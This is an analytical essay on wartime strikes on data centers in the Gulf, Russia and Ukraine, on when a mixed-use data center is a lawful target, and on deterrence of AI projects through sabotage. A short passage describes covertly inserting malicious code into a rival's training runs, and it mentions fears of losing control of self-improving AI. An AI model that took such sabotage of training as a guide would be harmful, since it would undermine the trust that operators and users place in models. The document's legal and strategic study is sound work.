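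The harm caused by the strike on the VK data center near St. Petersburg is still hard to isolate, because the attackers hit several targets that night. Drones reportedly hit a nearby electrical substation, and the attack also set fire to oil facilities and a warehouse of the online retailer Ozon. Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg* reports that about 20,000 people in the region lost electricity and at least one person died in the night's drone attacks. None of the reports ties the death to the data center.

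Zelensky also suggested that the strikes on Yandex had reduced activity by automated social media accounts. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns. Such an effect would have been convenient for Ukraine, because it would have meant that attacking a search and taxi company helped in the information war.

### Two justifications for the same strikes

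Governments in these wars justified attacks on data centers by arguing that the centers were helping the enemy fight and that the enemy had attacked similar things first.

| | Iran in the Gulf | Russia in Ukraine | Ukraine in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Claimed for the Bahrain site | Claimed for most of the sites it named | Claimed for VKontakte, reported for Yandex |
| Reciprocity | For bombing of civilian sites in Iran | Not the reason given for the named sites | For Russian attacks on data centers |
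| Known military effect | None confirmed | An army broadcaster went off the air | None confirmed |
| Main civilian effects | Banking and payment outages, lost data | Internet and television outages, disrupted missile alerts | Payment, taxi and cloud outages, postponed court hearings, lost data |

Iran and Ukraine argued both that the data centers were military targets and that attacking them was retaliation. A government that destroys an enemy missile doesn't need to call it retaliation, and one that bombs houses in revenge can't easily claim they were military targets. When a data center has both military and civilian users, its attacker can make whichever argument suits its audience, or both.

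The arguments differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone could confirm that Russia had hit Ukrainian data centers before October 8. Confirming that VK's servers met the needs of the Russian army would require records that neither VK nor the army is likely to publish. Only Ukraine claimed to be retaliating in kind. Iran also appealed to reciprocity, but it was responding to the bombing of civilian sites in general, and it hit a different type of target in another country.

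They also imply different conditions for stopping. Russia could protect its data centers by leaving Ukraine's alone if Ukraine was only retaliating, but if Ukraine was attacking them because they helped the Russian army or economy, it would have a reason to continue as long as the war lasted. Moscow could not tell from Ukraine's statements which motive Ukraine had. Russia's claims of military use likewise gave Ukrainian leaders no indication that sparing Yandex would make Kyiv's data centers safer.

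Ukraine's retaliatory strikes did not end Russia's attacks within two months. Russia attacked MKM Telecom in November and the data center in Dnipro on December 2. There might have been more such attacks without the retaliation, but nobody can tell from the sequence of events alone.

### Did the attacks spread to new kinds of target?

Iran threatened a much wider range of targets in the Gulf than it attacked. After hitting cloud data centers, it threatened a list of companies, an unfinished AI campus, and finally undersea cables. The later threats all came before any renewed war, and Iran may have made them partly because they were easy to make. The Times of Israel reported that Iran's leaders also believed a new American campaign would require a stronger response than the last one. If they meant it, Gulf states should expect attacks in a second round to be at least as severe as the March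 strikes.

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, data centers were the new kind of target. Russia had spent years attacking Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine had attacked Russian oil refineries and then the warehouses of online retailers. After October both sides kept hitting these older targets. The Russian strikes in November hit a refinery and substations as well as MKM Telecom, and the attack on Dnipro came on the same night as strikes on logistics centers in Odesa and Pryluky. Nothing in this pattern suggests that the data center strikes led either side to escalate further.

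A fire near Warsaw may be an exception. It broke out in late September, around the time of the first large attacks in Kyiv, at a ground station for Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine depends on. The station also serves other European users. Poland's digital affairs minister called the fire part of a hybrid war and said that much pointed to Russia, though he could not be certain. The fire is evidence of escalation only if Russia was responsible, in which case its campaign against Ukraine's communications had reached a NATO member.

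American pressure may have made data centers more attractive targets for Ukraine. President Trump blamed Ukraine for high diesel prices in the United States and had spent weeks urging Zelensky to stop attacking Russian energy infrastructure. Striking a taxi app's servers would not add to those prices. But Ukraine hit oil facilities on the same night as VKontakte, so it was attacking data centers in addition to energy infrastructure.

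The victims' responses could spread the risk to more countries. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reports that Russian companies began looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Russian government had made this difficult by requiring companies to store data in Russia. Ukraine had already put critical data on servers in allied European countries. Copies abroad make any single attack less damaging, but an attacker who wanted to destroy every copy might have to strike a country outside the war, as Iran did when it hit an American company's buildings in the Emirates.

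### Why these wars say little about a conflict between AI leaders

When the data centers were hit, Iran was already under American and Israeli attack, and Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war for more than four and a half years. Hitting one more type of building was a small step for these governments. If the United States or China bombed the other's data centers in peacetime, that would be a much larger step, and none of these cases shows a government deciding whether to take it.

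Most of the sites were also not primarily AI data centers. Amazon's Gulf data centers provided general cloud services, and most of the Ukrainian sites carried internet traffic or hosted websites and business software. Two of the Yandex sites did AI work alongside ordinary cloud computing, but they used older chips, and Yandex was well behind the leading AI companies. As far as anyone has shown, no attack in either war destroyed a model in training that could have changed which country led in AI.

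In explaining their attacks, Iran cited civilian sites and support for the US military, Russia cited communications and intelligence, and Ukraine cited retaliation and support for the Russian state. None of them said they were trying to stop a rival's AI. A government that attacked because it feared a rival's next AI model might strike earlier and hit more sites.

Neither war shows how two nuclear powers would behave if they began destroying each other's data centers, because the United States, Israel and Russia have nuclear weapons while Iran and Ukraine do not. Ukraine did attack Russia's largest data center, and Russia's later attacks on Ukrainian data centers were conventional. But Russia was already bombing Ukraine heavily, and it had little reason to treat the loss of Yandex's servers as a threat to its survival.

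The physical evidence applies more easily to data centers elsewhere. Drones carrying relatively small amounts of explosives put large data centers out of action, air defenses near the Russian sites failed to stop them, and customers without a second copy lost data permanently. A training campus in Texas has the same kinds of power and cooling equipment as one in Sasovo, but it is much farther from any enemy, and an attacker would probably need long-range missiles or people already inside the country to reach it.

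## When is a mixed-use data center a lawful target?

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all justified attacks on data centers by saying that sites they hit had helped an enemy's armed forces. Under the law of armed conflict, whether such an attack is lawful depends largely on whether the attacker had good reason to believe this. The law binds all sides equally, including the side that started the war, according to a guide to targeting in the Iran war on the legal website Just Security.

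Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, every object is either a military objective, which an army may attack, or a civilian object, which it may not. Officials often call bridges and power stations "dual-use", but Hathaway, Khan and Revkin point out in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* that international law has no such category. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the definition of a military objective is also customary law, which binds them too.

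The law forbids attacks on civilian objects, so it rules out most of what nuclear strategists meant by countervalue. But a military objective can be much less military than a missile silo. For example, a bridge qualifies if army supplies cross it.

### One hall out of ten

Suppose a bank, a hospital group and several hundred businesses rent nine of the ten halls in a commercial data center. The army of a country at war rents the tenth, where it runs software that finds possible targets in drone video.

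Under Article 52(2), a building can be a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action". A data center is not military by nature, and its location rarely matters, so whether it meets this test usually depends on its present use or its "purpose", which lawyers read as intended future use.

In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain that a contract between an army and a cloud company does not by itself make a data center a lawful target. The particular building has to serve the armed forces. Processing intelligence or running military AI would count, but storing personnel records for the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers would not. The software in the tenth hall clearly meets this test, and the nine civilian halls make no difference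 at this stage. In a later article, Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Schmitt gives the example of a power plant that contributes to military action because it supplies a command post, even though it sells nearly all its electricity to civilians.

Future use is harder to establish. A reasonable commander would need reliable evidence that the enemy will use the building for military purposes. The possibility of conversion is not enough, which matters for training campuses because almost any large cluster of AI chips could train a military model.

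Past use does not make a data center a lawful target either. The Intercept asked whether Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana, which helped build Claude, had become something like a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said it depended on what the site was doing when it was attacked. If it was still training a model that soldiers were using, for example to classify objects better, it could be a target. A government would have a much weaker case for attacking if it only feared what a rival's next commercial model might be able to do.

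### What counts as an advantage?

Destroying the building must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. If the army moves its software out and has no plans to return, the building becomes civilian again.

The advantage has to be military. Schmitt excludes economic, political and psychological gains, and the general aim of pressing an enemy to stop fighting. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the Gulf strikes as part of an effort to restore deterrence by harming America's allies. If that was Iran's only aim, the strikes fail this test even if they restored deterrence.

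One contrary ruling came in 2005, when the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found an attack on an Eritrean power station lawful, partly because the station was economically important. It also reasoned that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Schmitt objects that this takes the word "military" out of "military advantage". He is probably right, because an attacker could use the same argument to justify bombing homes.

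The calculation is harder if the army keeps a working copy of its software in another city. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying the first copy would still give the attacker a definite advantage, but a small one, which could justify less civilian harm than if there were no second copy. UNIDIR argues that the advantage must be assessed without regard to redundancy. Klonowska and Schmitt's approach fits the treaty better, since the treaty's test depends on the circumstances at the time and a working backup is surely one of them. Their approach may even be too generous to the attacker. If the second site takes over at once, it is hard to see what the attacker has gained, unless it plans to destroy that site too.

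### Can the attacker treat the building as one object?

Most lawyers hold that the army's use of the tenth hall makes the whole building a military objective, including the halls that the bank and the hospital group rent. Schmitt holds a minority view that the rest of the building remains civilian if an attacker can identify and strike only the part in military use. If the ten halls were separate buildings on one campus, only the army's building would be a target under either view.

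Lawyers also disagree about whether damage to the civilian halls counts when the attacker weighs civilian harm. The United States and Israel leave it out because they regard everything inside the building as part of the military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must include it. Hathaway and colleagues illustrate the American and Israeli position with a block of 30 apartments, one of which holds weapons. The attacker would count the deaths of people living in the other 29 apartments, but not the loss of their homes.

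Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, are stricter than the ICRC. They argue that a missile can't hit only the military servers, so an attack on a mixed-use data center risks being indiscriminate, which the Protocol forbids. The United States also starts from the fact that the building can't be divided, but concludes that all of it is a target.

Moffet and Travers rely on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. Under the manual, a cyberattack that harms a mostly civilian data center is unlawful if a more focused one would have worked. That argument is weaker for missiles, because the attacker may not have a more focused option. A missile strike on a building that qualifies as a military objective could still be unlawful, but more likely because it did too much civilian harm.

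### Which harms to civilians count?

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law provides no formula for weighing one against the other. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an unexpectedly bad outcome does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

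For the data center with ten halls, the sum depends heavily on which harms the attacker has to include.

| Expected harm | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A technician dies in the building | Yes |
| The strike destroys the bank's servers | Yes for the ICRC, no for the United States and Israel |
| The bank permanently loses its records | Disputed |
| A patient dies because the hospital's systems fail | Yes, if the attacker could have foreseen it |
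| Customers can't pay by card for two days | Probably not, unless this leads to physical harm |

Lawyers disagree about whether data is an object, so the status of the bank's records is disputed. If data is an object, destroying civilian records damages a civilian object, even if the bank can buy new servers the next day; otherwise, only the hardware counts. The same dispute applies to the customers who permanently lost data at Amazon's and Yandex's sites. But treating data as an object could also expose civilians to more attacks. UNIDIR notes that military data might then be a military objective in itself, which would give an attacker a further reason to destroy the building that houses it.

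The law on lost services is also unsettled. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, experts agree that mere inconvenience does not count, but disagree on whether a loss of function without physical harm ever does. They themselves would exclude the banking problems in Dubai unless these led to something like severe hunger. Inverarity (2026) reports in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* that Careem, a taxi and delivery platform, took 48 hours to restore its services after the Gulf strikes. By this standard, that outage would probably not count. The failed missile alerts in Ukraine are different because the danger to life is easy to foresee.

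Hathaway and colleagues want the law to count civilians' loss of an object's use and the cumulative harm of repeated attacks. Cumulative harm is especially relevant to data centers because one payment outage may be an inconvenience, but a series of them could leave people without wages or businesses without stock. An attacker that weighs each strike separately could miss most of the harm its campaign does.

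Civilian backups reduce the harm expected from a strike, which makes the strike easier to justify. Oddly, a bank that prepares well for an attack leaves its own data center with slightly less legal protection, though its customers are still better off with the backup.

### What did the attacker know?

An attacker must take all feasible precautions, including checking what the target is and looking for a less harmful way to get the same result. It might be able to cut off the army's access with a cyber operation, or to strike the tenth hall alone. Attacking at night may reduce deaths among staff, but it does little to protect patients at a hospital that needs its records at all hours.

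If the attacker remains in doubt about a normally civilian building, Article 52(3) requires it to presume the building is civilian. The US Defense Department's manual contains a similar presumption. If the attacker knows only that the cloud company has a contract with the army, and not which building the army uses, it may not attack this one. It has much better grounds if it has intercepted drone video on its way to the tenth hall. The strike may still be lawful if the army moved out last week and the attacker could not reasonably have known.

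Commanders never have complete certainty, and Klonowska and Schmitt say that the acceptable amount of doubt depends on the value of the target, the chance of success and the harm a mistake would cause. The attacker has to make this judgment before the strike and may not bomb a building to find out whether it is a military objective. Yet Iranian state television said the strikes on Amazon were meant to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy operations.

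Cloud companies' secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to meet its legal duties. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute told The Intercept that even the providers may not be able to tell which services a data center supports. An attacker that can't identify the hall the army uses probably can't identify the one the hospital uses either. Under the law, an attacker has to weigh only foreseeable harm, so hiding the customers' names may protect the army's software from attack but also keep harm to the hospital's patients from being weighed.

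### What the defender owes its own civilians

Article 58 and the matching customary rule require the defender to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt write that an army can do this by staying out of data centers that serve civilians, keeping its servers physically separate, or at least not sharing a site with critical services such as hospitals and banks.

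Moffet and Travers think states have a duty to physically separate military and civilian computing, just as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats this as an open question. Any such duty would require only what is "feasible," which gives armies considerable room, because they can take military success into account and argue that only commercial clouds have the capacity they need. In the Gulf it would also be unclear who should act, because an American military tenant would choose where to run its software, while the Emirates control the territory and Amazon controls the building.

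Even if the army in the tenth hall has neglected this duty, the attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations toward civilians.

### Could a data center with no military tenant be a target?

A mixed-use data center may be a lawful target under the American interpretation of Article 52(2). The United States counts objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability as military objectives, including some that help only by earning money. Defenders of this view cite the American Civil War, when the Union destroyed raw cotton because cotton exports paid for Confederate weapons. The United States later applied the same reasoning to the Islamic State's oil facilities and cash stores. French, British and Russian leaders also justified attacks on the group's oil by pointing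 to the income it produced.

Most states and legal experts reject the doctrine because they consider the link between revenue and fighting too remote. They warn that nearly any business that pays taxes could become a target. Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon lawyer, answers that an attack must offer a definite military advantage, so the doctrine covers only income that clearly pays for military action and that an enemy can't easily replace. Hathaway and colleagues reply that American attacks on oil, banks and factories in Iraq and Syria crippled whole communities along with the Islamic State.

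Applied to AI, the doctrine would make much of countervalue targeting lawful again. A government at war could argue that a cloud region with no military customers earned export income that paid for weapons. The United States would have a great deal to lose from this argument, because by Moffet and Travers's count it has 45 percent of the world's data centers on its territory, and an enemy could cite the Pentagon's own manual to justify attacking them.

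### The power grids of Iraq and Serbia

Electricity grids are the closest precedent, because a power station can supply both an air-defense radar and a maternity ward. In the 1991 war over Kuwait, the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical infrastructure and bridges. The Pentagon told Congress that it normally scheduled attacks on known dual-use facilities at night, when fewer people would be inside. Pictures of civilian casualties still caused an outcry at home.

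As its 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia went on, NATO widened its range of targets and hit utilities and a hydroelectric plant in Serbia. Some allies worried that the attacks the United States wanted would be unlawful, so the Americans set up their own approval process. A committee that later reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal said "opinions may differ" on whether dual-use objects are military objectives.

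According to Hathaway and colleagues, American forces in Iraq and NATO forces in Serbia also used weapons designed to disable power grids temporarily, because civilians would need them again. They accepted that they could attack the grid but limited the damage. In some ways this kind of restraint suits data centers less well, because repairing a data center can't bring back records that existed nowhere else, whereas a repaired grid can supply the same electricity as before.

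### Were the Gulf strikes lawful?

Legal opinion on Iran's attacks ranges from condemnation to uncertainty, and few lawyers have defended them. Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute took a similar view, telling Desmarais (2026), in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*, that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if it sustains military AI, but no public proof that the ones Iran attacked did so.

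Klonowska and Schmitt decline to give a final verdict. They doubt that the US military kept sensitive data in the Gulf, since its contractors must normally store data in the United States or on American bases. They think it more plausible that armed forces used the data centers there to run AI close to the fighting, but they found no evidence of that either.

On this evidence, the attacks in the Emirates were probably unlawful, because Iran needed good information about each building and has publicly offered only a general claim. It is less certain that they were war crimes, since that depends on whether Iranian commanders acted deliberately or recklessly, and nobody outside Iran knows what intelligence they had. If the drone that damaged Amazon's building in Bahrain was aimed at something else nearby, Iran would have to show that its target was lawful and that the expected damage to the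 building was not excessive.

Moffet and Travers found too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran. The site linked to Bank Sepah is a hard case because paying soldiers is more closely connected to an army than earning export income is, but late wages do not immediately stop soldiers from fighting.

Abuwasel (2026), a lawyer who practices in the Emirates, gives a broader defense of attacks on the cloud in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War*. He writes that private technology inevitably becomes a legitimate target once armed forces use part of it. He cites a British company whose undersea telegraph cables the US Navy cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. The cables carried Spanish government messages, and in 1923 a tribunal denied the company compensation. The case is a good reason to expect that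 Amazon will not recover its losses from Iran, but it is much weaker support for the strikes, since it predates the Protocol by more than half a century and Amazon's buildings may have had no military users.

The digital rights group SMEX takes the opposite position, that data centers should not be considered lawful targets. This goes too far as a general statement of current law, because a data center that runs an army's targeting software is as good an example of a military objective as most bridges.

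### Retaliation is no substitute

Ukraine said its strikes on Yandex were retaliation, but that could not make them lawful, because the Protocol forbids its parties to attack civilian objects in reprisal. Ukraine needed evidence that each of the three data centers was helping Russia's armed forces.

The United States disputes that customary law contains the same ban. But even where the law may allow reprisals, Schmitt explains, a government must first give a warning, try other remedies and demand that its enemy stop breaking the law. It may retaliate only against the state responsible. Iran therefore could not lawfully destroy buildings in the Emirates in reprisal for the American bombing of civilian sites.

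### A limit that both sides can see

Some of these rules would work as limits in a war because anyone can check whether a government is following them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) states that American ownership or ties do not make a company a military objective. Iran's later threat against 18 American companies plainly ignored this rule, and outsiders could tell without inspecting any servers. They could also tell that a government was breaking the rules if it declared a whole cloud industry a target, because the law requires a separate judgment about each building.

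The limit is much harder to see at a single mixed-use site than it was in the Korean War, when both sides could find the Chinese border on a map. The legal status of a data center can change when a customer signs in from an air base, and the enemy may learn of this late or not at all. The two sides could therefore sincerely disagree about whether a strike was lawful. If both armies depend heavily on commercial clouds, many sites could qualify as military objectives. Their protection would then depend mostly on proportionality, which each government would assess for itself, using secret information and, in some cases, different rules about what to count.

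Article 56 of the Protocol protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. An air force can recognize a dam from outside without knowing who buys its electricity. Data centers have no comparable protection. James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes told Desmarais that an agreement to ban attacks on them was unlikely while governments were openly willing to hit critical infrastructure.

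## Do plans to deter AI projects by sabotage treat compute as force or as value?

A government would have a weak legal case if it bombed a rival's training campus because it feared the next model. Yet Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, depends on governments being ready to carry out similar attacks, ranging from quiet intrusions into a rival's networks to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues present the target as a future weapon, which makes the plan look like counterforce. But they also expect the same kind of chips to produce much of a country's wealth, and the threat of losing that wealth may make MAIM a better deterrent.

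### The feared monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that one state will gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think this could happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months might then become too large for anyone to close.

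Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with such a lead could develop weapons faster than its rivals could respond, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that the state might also lose control of its own AI, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies.

Promises from the United States would probably not reassure its rivals. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds it hard to imagine anything the country could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept this constraint. *Against racing to AGI* also treats preventive war as more plausible when the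 leading country cannot credibly commit itself in advance.

On this view, a training run is preparation for conquest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Hendrycks and Khoja add that in this case they would be military geniuses. They argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, so sabotaging the attempt would be self-defense. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's 2025 RAND commentary on the proposal, had called the threat "unilateral and coercive". The two sides disagree partly because they classify the target differently, since sabotage sounds like defense if it stops a weapon but like coercion if it threatens a country's leading industry until the government gives in.

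Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers. In support, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. These points are good evidence that a capable state could sabotage a project, but they do not show that fear of sabotage has made any state hold back. Companies are still planning sites of several gigawatts, though ordinary expansion may not be the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

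### Which attacks deny, and which punish?

One way to tell denial from punishment is whether the attack would still work if the victim never learned who carried it out. Sabotage that ruins a training run delays the model either way. Punishment meant to change a government's mind works only if the government knows who is inflicting it and what would make it stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on the victim identifying the attacker, which suggests they mean it mainly as denial.

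The ladder in the original paper runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Beyond these, the paper mentions wider hostilities and threats to assets unrelated to AI. The classification in the last column below is an interpretation, not part of the proposal.

| Step | What the project loses | Who else suffers | Denial or punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Secrecy, and its lead if spies copy the model | Almost nobody | Denial, if the theft closes the gap |
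| Covert sabotage | Time and confidence in its results | Few people, if the damage stays inside the project | Denial |
| Open cyberattack on a data center or power plant | Time and computing capacity | Other customers of the same site or plant | Both |
| Physical strike on a data center | Chips, buildings and time | Staff, other customers, investors | Both |
| Wider hostilities | Perhaps nothing directly | Potentially the whole society | Mostly punishment |

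Theft is the least harmful way to deny a rival its monopoly. A defender of MAIM, commenting on an article by two of its critics, wrote that stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between states. The victim keeps its model, and no customer loses service. But theft may not be enough. Delaney points out that China has fewer AI chips and might be unable to compete even with the same models.

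Covert sabotage can also leave the building intact. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States could no longer trust its models for sensitive military work. Businesses that used those models would have reason to distrust them too.

The distinction becomes much harder to maintain once an attack interrupts power or destroys hardware. A power plant that supplies a training campus may also supply a town. Delaney's list of possible attacks goes further than the original paper's and ends with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. This would be an attack on a whole society to stop one kind of project, and Delaney thinks China is far less likely to attempt it than to use cyberattacks.

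### Chips as wealth

A physical strike is hard to describe as denial alone, given the original paper's account of economic competition. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a kind of currency of economic power. They reason that an AI agent that can do skilled work turns capital into labor, so a country with more chips and better models has something like a larger workforce. If they are right, an attacker that destroys a cluster to stop a training run also destroys machines that could have done civilian work once the run was over.

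Suppose AI does a fifth of all the work in a country, spread evenly over its chips, and an attack on one project destroys half of those chips. The country loses about a tenth of its productive capacity until it can replace them or find people to do the work. No country depends on AI this much today, but a strike on compute would do more harm to society as AI becomes more useful. The more accurate the paper's economic forecast is, the less its plan resembles an attack on a missile silo.

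Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize part of this problem and suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would reduce the risk of attacking data centers that only run consumer services. Inspections would help a great deal if the dangerous projects had their own buildings. If a project shared a campus with ordinary cloud customers, an inspector could confirm that it was there, but the project would be no easier to attack separately.

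### Does the threat need civilian losses to work?

Rehman and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up to avoid sabotage or suffers the sabotage, so it might as well pursue the program. David Abecassis similarly argued that an attack would not do a determined rival enough harm to deter it.

A simple model shows how much this depends on what else the attack destroys. Let V be the value of succeeding, C the cost of trying, q the probability that sabotage stops the project, and L the additional loss to the country if it does. Giving up is worth zero. The expected value of continuing is:

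(1 − q)V − C − qL

The figures here are invented, with V set at 100.

| Situation | q | C | L | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage harms only the project | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Continue |
| Sabotage also destroys civilian services | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | −6 | Stop |
| The state pays for protection that doesn't work | 0.8 | 25 | 0 | −5 | Stop |
| The state pays for protection that partly works | 0.6 | 25 | 0 | 15 | Continue |

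If sabotage would harm only the AI project, the threat of it deters only when the sabotage is very likely to succeed or the project is expensive to attempt. The prospect of also losing civilian services can deter a project that would otherwise go ahead. When a data center also runs those services, the threat may therefore be more effective, but carrying it out does more harm.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that continues its AI project. States could push the rival toward safer methods by tying the threat to especially risky ones, such as an intelligence recursion. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, which raises C in the model, but that spending deters less if the protection works, as the last row shows. Their argument about methods is stronger, because a rival that can reach a similar goal more safely gives up less by complying.

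They add that a rival that ignored warnings and minor sabotage would reveal its belligerence, and other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not say what those steps are, but the steps would include physical strikes and wider hostilities on the paper's escalation ladder. So MAIM's justification as self-defense rests on denying a rival its AI project, but deterring a determined rival probably also requires some threat of punishment.

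### What did the CNAS study recommend?

In August 2026 the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI* considered what the United States might do if China were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official and deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program. He assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed, without predicting when it would arrive, and asked how the two countries might behave.

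Stokes discusses sabotaging the leading state's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he reasons that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct below the threshold of war. He calls missiles and bombs the "final option", the most dangerous and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He writes that data centers can be bombed with conventional weapons, but that this would cross a threshold the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

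This ranking concerns how the other government might react, not how much its people would lose. A cyberattack that shut down a busy cloud region for a month could harm more civilians than bombing an unfinished training campus. If China judged attacks mainly by their effects on society, it might rank them differently than Stokes does.

Some press reports presented the final option as advice. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed that advice, in its headline, to a former Obama administration official. The same article said that Iran's strikes on Amazon had knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but there is no public confirmation of this.

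None of the nine recommendations in the CNAS study calls for a strike. The closest is to conduct a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* more accurately reports that Stokes wants agencies to assess what intelligence they would need to justify aggressive measures. Stokes recommended preparing for the decision without saying what it should be. Chinese officials would still have reason to worry, because a government that has rehearsed an attack can carry it out more easily.

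Other parts of Stokes's study weaken the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, since it would still have to apply AGI to useful tasks at a reasonable cost. He also finds that AGI matters much less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, at least for now, so a large Chinese data center may well be used for something else. He lists economic growth and productive capacity, along with new military capabilities, among the ways AGI could shift power. By that account, even a strike meant only to stop AGI would partly target the country's future wealth.

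### How Chinese media described the targets

The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the data centers "civilian infrastructure" and said that talk of using force against them was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that once governments could label supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a strategic threat, the global digital order would collapse. Guancha, a Chinese news site, also called the targets civilian infrastructure and said the idea would push technological competition toward a shooting war.

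Neither article is an official statement of Chinese policy, and both presented an option in an American study as a proposal to attack. They are weak evidence of how Chinese commanders would classify a particular site, since it might well have military users that neither publication would mention, and somewhat better evidence of how China would describe an attack in public. Ukraine's foreign minister also called his country's data centers civilian after Russia bombed them, and almost any government in that position would have reason to do the same.

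A government that calls a data center civilian may still respond severely to an attack on it. Global Times noted that China and the United States are nuclear powers and said that the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration". An American president who ordered a limited attack on an AI project could not count on China to treat it as limited, even if China agreed that the building contained no weapons.

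### A red line around what the chips are doing

A state that threatens sabotage must also indicate what would trigger it. In a nuclear crisis, a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent. A country can enlarge its clusters and training runs a little at a time, never giving its rival an obvious moment to act. They call this the "salami slicing problem".

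Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, because a huge fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human researchers would clearly justify disruption. Abecassis thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

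Even a slow recursion would be hard to use as a limit on targeting, because it is a process that runs on chips, not a place or a type of building. A company could start one by changing the software in a data center that still served its usual customers. Rehman and colleagues warned that states with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would carry this risk, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point about the fear that could prompt an early attack, but MAIM also specifies what to attack, and a mistaken attack on an ordinary cloud region would mostly harm civilians.

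Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test the exact threshold. Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same policy against MAIM. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, under which a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and conclude that China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project.

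The strength of each argument depends on how Washington would classify the target. The nuclear threat would probably seem irrelevant if Washington saw the sabotage as an extension of espionage against a research project. But it might apply if Washington saw an attack on infrastructure that banks and hospitals use, and China would have to consider this before acting. Ambiguity about red lines can therefore discourage sabotage of an AI project as well as deter the project itself.

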